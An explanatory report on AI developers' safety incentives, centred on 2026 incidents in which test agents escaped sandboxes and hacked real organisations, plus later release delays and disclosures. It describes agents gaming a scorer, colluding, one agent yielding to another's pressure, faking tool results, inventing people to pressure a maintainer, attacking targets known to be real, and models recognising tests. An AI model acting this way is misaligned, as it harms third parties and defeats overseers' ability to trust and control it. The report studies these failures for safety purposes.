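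An AI model used as a tester may share blind spots with similar models it tests, and it could also make the tests themselves unreliable. OpenAI lists altering evaluation code and results among the ways a model could corrupt the research that later safety decisions rely on. Anthropic acknowledged a related risk with Opus 4.6, because its staff had used the model, under time pressure, to fix problems in the software for testing it.

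Researchers can also look inside a model. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams tried to discover a goal planted in a model. The three teams that could study the model's parameters and training data succeeded, and the one that could only talk to the model failed. Anthropic's researchers found patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to recognising that it was being tested. When they weakened some of these patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, so the original test results probably made it look a little safer than it was.

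This is the most promising answer to Häggström, because it doesn't rely on what the model reveals. But finding a goal that colleagues planted is easier than ruling out every goal that might have arisen unintentionally, and four teams are a small sample.

### The climber and the chalk

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that companies could make matters worse by finding and fixing faults. They use the analogy of a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling. If she falls now she may break a few bones, but if she falls from higher up she will die, so the kind thing is to refuse her the chalk.

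Their argument about AI has the same structure. It assumes that a serious failure will happen eventually, that the failure will be worse if AI is more powerful by then, and that safety work delays the failure until AI is more powerful. If people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse, they shouldn't do the safety work. The three philosophers define a failure as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people, though they think other definitions would work too. They present the argument as a puzzle that is surprisingly hard to solve.

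The effect is easy to reproduce with numbers. Let a failure do 2 units of damage in the first year, 4 in the second, 8 in the third and so on, and let q be the chance of failure in each year that AI has not yet failed. The expected damage from the first failure is

2q / (2q − 1)

as long as q is above one half. At q = 75% it is 3 units. If safety work lowers q to 60%, it rises to 6.

This depends on the failure being certain. If q instead starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance that a failure ever happens is only about 19%. But the damage doubles each year, so the expected damage stays at roughly 0.2 units a year. For it to fall, the probability of failure has to shrink faster than the damage grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve that fast, because every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and because preventing all harm takes far more precision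 than causing some.

Another reply is that people learn from failures. The philosophers answer that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse, and that organisations may learn too slowly to keep up. They also consider a terrorist who plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village would make the first attack bigger, yet one should obviously save it. They agree that one should if the later attacks are certain and saving the village doesn't affect them, but with AI nobody can be sure that either condition holds.

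Unlike the climber, a developer can learn from failures in tests, where a model can fail without killing anyone. It can learn from 700 escapes from a practice sandbox much as it would from a real escape, provided that it looks for the cause and doesn't just train the model to pass. The philosophers' warning is more convincing when fixing a problem allows a developer to release a more powerful system. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and, nearly two months later, released GPT-6.2 Astra with stronger safeguards as its most capable model for complex professional work.

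Cappelen and colleagues make an exception for measures that work like handles fixed to the rock, which help a climber get higher but which she can also grab as she falls. OpenAI had a similar safeguard with GPT-4o. It ran the model on computers it controlled, so it could restore the old version in a day. A developer that has published its model's parameters can't do that.

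## Can an AI system do harm before it is released?

An AI system can do harm before it is released, because it may have been acting on real computers for months by the time the company makes its final safety checks. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o did its harm after release, when the company could still replace it.

During training, developers have a model practise tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or rebuilding a program and reward successful attempts, so the model is already taking actions before anyone has evaluated it. In evaluations, testers ask it to attempt difficult and sometimes dangerous tasks. During internal deployment, employees give it real work and access to the company's systems. At any of these stages, someone could also steal the model's weights, the stored numbers that make it work.

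Better tests before release don't remove this harm. If one in ten withheld systems does harm anyway, as in the earlier example, then 10% of hazardous systems do harm even when the tests are perfect and companies withhold every system they know is dangerous.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Agents running on the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, running with reduced safeguards.

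OpenAI reports in its technical account that between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took login credentials and a limited amount of private data, and copied some of the data to public pages. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the models and datasets that the company offers to the public.

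Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it and that it had informed law enforcement, but it didn't know whose system it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's staff found credentials connecting their agents to the attack only on 20 July, while investigating an alert about their own network. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* points out that OpenAI told the public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face had.

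OpenAI could have stopped the agents sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. In May, agents in training runs reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but were advised that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of a software service in the research environment. They repaired the service and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again the next day.

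The leaders who handled the July outage hadn't grasped the importance of what the other team had seen in May, and OpenAI took about eight weeks to connect the facts. GM had the same problem with its ignition switch. Its engineers and lawyers each knew some of the facts, but the company took about ten years to connect them.

Hugging Face also had trouble investigating. It wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim from a criminal. It had to use GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without the safeguards that hindered its investigation.

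### Seven hundred agents in search of a better score

OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, study the agents' behaviour on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

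Many of these agents had tasks they couldn't solve. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a general way to produce correct answers without doing the work. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got the answers, so they spent days trying to find out how it worked and how to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer.

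OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing by breaking in.

The agents carried out the attack in pursuit of a test score. No criminal had asked for it, and METR found little evidence that the agents were motivated to deceive people. Keeping a model from the public stops malicious customers from using it, but does nothing to prevent this kind of harm.

Agents running on the same models also behaved differently. Some read the messages, concluded that the attack was unethical and refused to take part. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent told it to. So a tester who watched a single agent might have seen only good behaviour, and testing even a thousand agents one at a time might not have revealed how they would behave as a group.

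OpenAI limited the investigation by choosing the period to be studied and excluding its own safeguards and response. The researchers also had far too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. More than 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that an agent had faked. The fakes they found were small and easy to spot, but a company needs reliable transcripts to look for past incidents.

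### Six runs out of 141,006

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into a total of three real organisations during six of 141,006 test runs. The earliest incidents dated from April.

Claude had been doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must break into a computer and retrieve hidden information. Irregular, an outside company, ran the test environment. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

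In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers, including one at a security company, and then used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

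Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. By 24 July it had found all three incidents. It notified the victims on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it initially managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

Such rare events are hard to find by sampling. A random sample of 3,000 runs would have had only about a 12% chance of including any of the six. Anthropic found them because it searched the whole collection for one particular problem, which it knew to look for because of OpenAI.

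Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since Claude was following its instructions and had false information about its surroundings. That explains most of what happened, but in all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it wasn't. Only the research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic hopes this means that newer models behave better, though it admits that three incidents are too few to tell.

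Either way, someone who relies on a company's tests is also relying on the company, and its contractors, to run them competently.

### Meta and Google

Irregular also tested models for other developers. On 5 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test, and Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed the incident to a configuration error. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the other company's internal systems. Fortune (2026) noted that journalists had the story first. Meta disclosed little, and NPR's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) called its statement brief and vague.

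Google's case took longer to become public. In May, Gemini broke into three companies during a capture-the-flag exercise run by Irregular. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after a *Wall Street Journal* report, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. One of the companies had the same name as a fictional target. According to Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, Gemini reportedly took no information, and Google said it had made sure the three companies knew.

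Google argued that it did not need to announce the incidents, because Gemini had stopped itself each time and the safety checks had worked as intended. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Irregular told all the affected developers about the problem in late July. Google therefore waited about seven weeks to disclose the incidents, and did so only after the press had reported them.

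Its argument is reasonable if the only purpose of disclosure is to warn victims. But Irregular said the same problem had affected several developers. If somebody had discovered and published Anthropic's April incidents at the time, Google could have checked its own tests before May. The companies also shared a contractor, so their precautions failed together.

### The government's own testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident while comparing two simulated computer networks by having agents attempt a hacking challenge on them. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, giving them internet access and switching off the developers' cybersecurity filters to find the limits of what the models could do.

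AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unauthorised actions that agents took on the live internet, spread across ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to put pressure on the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world.

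AISI's own security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour. The institute publicly disclosed the incident on 4 August. The same day, a second independent tester reported further cases, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

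AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as the models improved. Commercial pressure doesn't explain this mistake, because AISI has no products or competitors. A well-intentioned company could make the same mistake.

Mythos 5 acted without authorisation in 9 of its 43 runs at AISI (21%), whereas Anthropic found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. The comparison isn't fair, because the tasks, models and internet access differed, but the gap is a reason to doubt that a low rate in one test environment will hold in another.

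### Who found out, and when

| Whose test | First known break-in or unauthorised action | How it came to light | When the tester or developer went public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 11 July | The victim's monitoring | 21 July, after 10 days |
| Anthropic | April | A review of old test runs | 30 July, after three to four months |
| Meta | Unclear | A press report | 5 August |
| Google | May | A press report | 18 September, after about four months |
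| AISI | 25 July | AISI's own monitoring | 4 August, after 10 days |

Of these testers, only AISI caught the behaviour through its own monitoring before a victim, a journalist or a later review revealed it. Even the companies' own reviews happened because Hugging Face detected the attack. OpenAI then admitted its part, Anthropic searched its records and told Irregular, and Irregular told the other developers. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, as Anthropic's victims missed theirs, some of these incidents might still be secret.

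The victims weren't customers for the model that harmed them, and in several cases the model wasn't yet a product. In Klein and Leffler's mechanism, a company stays honest because disappointed buyers would leave. That mechanism has little effect when a model has no buyers and the person harmed doesn't know who did it. The developer's general reputation can still suffer once the public finds out, and victims can sue if they learn whom to sue.

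### How much can companies repair?

There are fairly strong reasons not to be alarmed. Most of the damage was limited to credentials, some private data and a lot of work for security staff. Anthropic, Meta and Google could trace their cases to a faulty test environment, which is much easier to repair than a model with bad intentions. Irregular says it has fixed all the problems it knows of.

The incidents also led to changes, including pauses in training. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models during all training and evaluation that involves tool use. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. Under that rule, the ExploitGym run might well have ended in June. AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access each time.

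OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company improved its monitoring with hindsight, and the next incident may look different. Its repair in early July, which also addressed the problem as staff understood it at the time, lasted a day.

Testers have to remove some safeguards to learn what a model could do for a criminal who gets around them. OpenAI found that putting the model back into its normal ChatGPT setup could make it more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems in ExploitGym. At that ratio, if a company ran one task in a hundred without safeguards, those runs would account for about half of the expected harm. This figure is only illustrative, since customers rarely ask for anything like ExploitGym, but it shows why a test environment for a powerful model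 may need stronger containment than the product does.

These incidents could be the kind of small failure that LeCun and others expect engineers to learn from. OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agrees but fears it "might be the last one we get". The agents were trying to get answers to a test, and the same access could have done far more damage if their goal had been to destroy data. AISI says that in several of its cases the margin between success and failure was narrow and the outcome depended on alert people.

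The behaviour may also occur outside laboratories. Willison (2026) quotes Matthew Green, who argues that personal agents connected by email and shared documents would have everything needed for a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself.

### Models at work inside the company

OpenAI's research model would never have gone through a release check, because OpenAI never planned to release it. The same is true of any model a company builds only for its own use. Companies may also use other models internally for months before customers see them, and rules that cover release don't necessarily cover that period.

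Internal agents can work close to training programs, safety tests and security systems that outsiders never reach. In a test on 19 July, OpenAI's agents misbehaved and gained full administrator access to a cluster of the company's research computers. In a separate test that day, agents from a different unreleased model also misbehaved, using material that the earlier agents had left behind to regain control of a service.

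There are also fewer people to notice a problem before release. When GPT-4o flattered its users, thousands of them complained within days. When a system is used only internally, the company depends on its own staff and monitors to notice problems. Before July, OpenAI monitored most of its employees' use of programming agents, but not the tests in which the trouble started.

Delaying a model's release can lengthen the time during which it could do harm inside the company. Suppose a company delays a release by three months for more testing but lets its engineers keep using the model. It gives up three months of sales but still gets faster research, which weakens the commercial pressure to stop using the model. The public is safer from misuse during that time, but no safer from what the model might do inside the company.

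### Stolen weights

A stolen model can harm the public as much as one released without safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copy. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and can train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

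A model's weights can get out before its developer releases them to the public. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online for everyone. LLaMA was not very dangerous. A year later, Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways an attacker could steal a frontier model's weights, from bribing employees to breaking into the computers. They doubted that companies could soon keep out the most capable governments without help.

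A model could in principle steal its own weights by copying itself out of the company's systems. Anthropic reports that Claude didn't copy itself out of the test environment in any of its three incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI tightened access to its models' weights and locked away the research model's weights.

Companies have a stronger commercial reason to prevent theft of a model's weights than to prevent most other harms, because the weights are very valuable and a competitor could use them. But that is a reason to protect the company's lead over its competitors, not to protect the public. If a foreign intelligence service secretly copied a model and used it to attack hospitals, the developer wouldn't lose any customers to it and might never find out about the theft.

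## What have AI companies done when safety and release conflicted?

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies repeatedly had to choose between releasing a model on time and dealing with a danger first. Their choices are the most direct evidence about h, the share of hazardous systems that companies withhold once tests have revealed the danger. But nobody can calculate h from them, because outsiders hear about some choices more often than others. Suppose companies know that 100 of their systems are hazardous and withhold 50. If they announce 45 of the 50 they withhold, and journalists discover only 10 of the 50 they release, companies will seem to withhold 82% of hazardous systems. Outsiders can also underestimate h, since a company may quietly drop a model that they never knew existed.

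### Anthropic and Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them. Anthropic gave the model to more than 40 organisations. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the company refused to release it to the public until safeguards were in place for its most dangerous abilities.

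OpenAI had also withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared people would use it to write fake news. It released that version in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse, and some researchers thought the episode was a publicity stunt. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) points out that Anthropic had much better evidence of danger, because Claude Mythos had already found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers.

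Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical account of Anthropic's caution, reports that the company held Mythos back from February to June. Dario Amodei later wrote that by waiting, Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to wait. According to *AI 162 visions of mythos*, Anthropic described the model as very expensive to run and wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release. If the model would have earned little anyway, Anthropic gave up less by waiting. Safety and cost may both have mattered, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would still have waited if the model had been cheap to run.

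### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed down several times after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new controls. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

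OpenAI delayed Astra only briefly. It concluded on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level, and began releasing it two days later. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would initially limit the strongest cybersecurity functions to trusted testers. Restricting one dangerous function costs a company much less than withholding the whole model, because it can still sell the rest.

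Limiting who can use a model's hacking functions works only if the danger is confined to those functions. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra was also better at avoiding monitoring, which could make it harder to know what the model was doing. Limiting access doesn't solve that problem, and OpenAI released the model anyway.

OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework at the time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) explains that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. That was a good reason to update it, but when a company changes its rules while one of its models is close to a limit, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is improving the rules or loosening them.

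In late September, after an agent got around network restrictions during training, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools. It also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within the limits its users had set. It had evidently restarted at least some of the paused work by the time it released GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later.

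A source told Axios that the Hugging Face break-in had started a broader shift in how AI labs thought about scaling safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). OpenAI also had to satisfy investigators and prepare for a stock market listing. If it paused partly to protect its reputation, that supports the view that incentives can make companies careful. But the August pauses came after the harm, and after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

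GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence because OpenAI's own tests found the problem before customers had the model. However, OpenAI also had a commercial interest in fixing it.

### Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, including whether they are willing or required to hold a model back.

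The training delay was separate from Anthropic's decisions about finished models, though some news reports treated it as a delay to a finished model. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, weren't good enough. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it kept testing and improved its monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling these delays costly.

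The limit on internal use is unusual. In August, Anthropic had described an unreleased "Model 2" that its employees used heavily for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release.

Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the training delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei promised to extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January. But according to WPXI, he still thought stopping AI development altogether was infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

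Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The author still believes that Anthropic did delay something, because it had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

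Anthropic's recent growth allows a rough estimate of what a six-week delay might cost. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. If growth continued at that rate, depended entirely on new models, and every later model arrived six weeks late, revenue at any given time would be about 16% lower than otherwise, or roughly $2.6 billion less in a quarter of that size. Existing models also attract new customers, so the real loss is probably smaller, unless competitors use the delay to win customers permanently.

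Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decision.

### Shorter tests and late reports

The record from 2025 is less encouraging. In April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Testers of GPT-4 had been given about six months, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities came to light only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Automation does let a company run thousands of test questions in the time a person needs for a few, but automated tests mostly find the problems they were designed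 to find. That same month, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, a problem its tests had missed.

In May, more than a dozen AI professionals told CNBC about a wider shift from research to products (*AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products*, NBC Los Angeles). They said employees felt they couldn't risk falling behind. In February, Google co-founder Sergey Brin had urged staff to stop "building nanny products". James White, whose company audits AI models' security, thought newer models were easier to trick into giving dangerous answers. He earns money from such audits, but he had also tested models from several big developers.

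Companies also released models before publishing their safety results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short safety report about three weeks later, although it had promised the White House in 2023 to publish such reports for significant new models. Google called the first release experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. A company may test a model without publishing a report, but customers then have to take its word for the results.

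In 2023, Anthropic promised that before it reached one level of its safety rules, it would define the next in detail. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that it hadn't fully done so when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, a model it thought might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a 2024 revision. It did release Opus 4 with stronger protections, so it neglected its preparations for later models more than its safeguards for this one.

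### What Grok's failures cost

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X, the social network xAI owned. The company apologised and blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours. The update included an instruction not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. The day after the posts, xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, but did not publish a system card for it until August. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for releasing the model without one.

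The posts did little visible financial damage to xAI. Within a week, the US Defense Department announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million, along with similar ones for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

Around the beginning of 2026, X users had Grok edit photographs of real women, and some children, to undress them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled Grok's images and estimated that it had made about three million sexualised ones in eleven days. X first restricted the feature to paying subscribers, which let the company keep earning money from it, and only later said it would block such edits of real people.

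This time governments reacted. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for some weeks, and British and European Union regulators and California's attorney general opened investigations. Meanwhile, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. SpaceX bought xAI in February, and when SpaceX went public in June, investors valued it at about $1.75 trillion (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026). Much of that value presumably comes from rockets and satellites, so it is a poor measure of what investors thought of Grok.

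As in Bengio and colleagues' example, the people harmed weren't the feature's users. Most of the pressure on xAI seems to have come from governments and bad publicity.

### DeepSeek V3.2

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model V3.2 in December 2025 for anyone to download. Its technical report described the model's design and its performance on mathematics, programming and agent tasks, but included no safety tests. DeepSeek may have run some, since three months earlier it had published safety results for an older model, R1.

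In September 2025, American government testers used a common trick to get around the safeguards of a version of DeepSeek's R1. It answered 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The testers may have been biased because their government competes with China, but anyone can download the model and repeat the test.

### Scoring companies against their promises

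Individual cases can mislead, so researchers have also scored companies systematically. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues created a detailed scoring guide from the eight commitments that 16 companies had made to the White House since 2023, including promises to test models before release and protect their weights. They then looked for public evidence that each company had kept these commitments.

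OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. These security scores may be too low, because the method measures what companies disclose. A company that guards its weights well but keeps the details secret, perhaps to avoid helping thieves, would score badly.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on AI, has an expert panel grade companies on a wider range of safety practices. In December 2025 the panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI the best grade, a C+, while xAI, Meta and DeepSeek each got a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to control much more powerful AI. The institute's views may have influenced its choice of questions, but its ranking roughly matches the cases here. The companies that wrote the most detailed rules also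 held back most often. They may be more careful or just better at publicising their caution.

| Case | Danger or gap | Who found it | What the company did | Visible cost to the company | Could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's testing, April 2025 | Less time to find dangers | Testers, through the press | Defended its faster tests | None | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | No safety report at release | Outsiders | Published one about three weeks later | None | Yes |
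| Grok, July 2025 | Antisemitic posts | Users | Apologised and changed the instructions | Bad publicity | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2, December 2025 | No reported safety tests | Readers of its technical report | Released the weights | None | They can test the model themselves |
| Grok, January 2026 | Sexualised images of real people | Victims and users | Restricted the feature in steps | Temporary bans and investigations | Yes |
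| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Anthropic | Limited access to selected organisations | Part of its lead | Partly, through those organisations |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | Agents that evaded restrictions | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Paused some training and other work | Weeks of work | Mostly not |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Hacking ability at the Critical level | OpenAI | Released it with limits on cyber functions | A short delay | They can test the public version |
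| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Going beyond what users allowed | OpenAI | Cancelled the release | Nearly two months until the next model | Only that it never came out |
| Anthropic's delays, November 2026 | Weak misuse filters and possible theft of weights | Anthropic | Delayed pretraining and general releases | At least six weeks | Mostly not |

Although outsiders can usually see a harmful product, they can't see whether a company has decided against a training run. A company that does hold back therefore gets less credit than it deserves, and one that falsely claims to may get too much.

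Most of the cases of restraint in the table also involve hacking or agents that exceed their permissions. Companies have strong reasons of their own to prevent both, because the victims may be business customers, other technology companies or the developer itself. None of these cases shows a company giving up a profitable product to prevent a slow harm that nobody could trace to the company.

### What Anthropic tells investors

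To sell shares to the American public, companies must file a prospectus, called an S-1, and they can be sued if it misleads investors. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's prospectus, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times. It made a net loss of $80.7 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). About $72 billion of the loss was an accounting charge caused by the rise in the company's value, and thezvi considers Anthropic profitable for most purposes.

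Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company regularly judges whether a model is safe enough to release, but can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate or that it will correctly identify which abilities to restrict. It also acknowledges that models may recognise its tests, and calls this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

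Companies often list every risk they can think of so that investors can't complain later. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that a long list is common. But a company that wanted only to attract investors would be unlikely to volunteer that it can't fully check its own product.

Anthropic also tells investors that a safety failure could damage its brand and finances, which is the incentive people rely on when they trust companies to prevent hazardous deployments. It adds that a serious incident at any frontier developer could hurt the whole industry. This gives Anthropic a reason to care about its competitors' safety, but it also means that some of the damage from Anthropic's own mistakes would fall on competitors.

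Anthropic's spending commitments create pressure in the other direction. Customers mostly pay according to how much they use its models, while many of its computing costs are fixed. It expects to owe SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month under one set of agreements alone. Slower growth could therefore strain its finances, and Klein and Leffler's theory predicts that a company in financial trouble will care less about its reputation. Anthropic isn't in that position now, since it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June.

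Anthropic's public shareholders won't be able to use their votes to force faster or more cautious releases, because a single share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Hindustan Times notes that Anthropic doesn't give investors a figure for its safety spending. Anthropic said separately in October that safety work had used about 6% of its research computing power during a sample week in July.

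thezvi thinks that the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. The training delay is an example. In October, Anthropic listed it for investors among the risks, because such measures could slow its progress compared with competitors. In November, Amodei presented it to the public as part of an argument for slowing down the whole industry. Both descriptions can be true, but each suited its audience.

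### The share price on the day of the delay

WPXI reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November to close at $106.45. Scripps News put the company's value at around $1.3 trillion, so the rise added roughly $200 billion. Investors may have been rewarding the company for the delay.

There are good reasons to doubt that they were. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* reported that MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Funds that copy an index have to buy the shares in it. Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* reported an estimate that such purchases, across all the major indexes, could exceed $19 billion in Anthropic's first month.

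But traders had known about the MSCI decision for more than a week and could have bought earlier. Joining an index doesn't always raise a company's share price, either. SpaceX's shares fell nearly 7% the day it joined the Nasdaq 100, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

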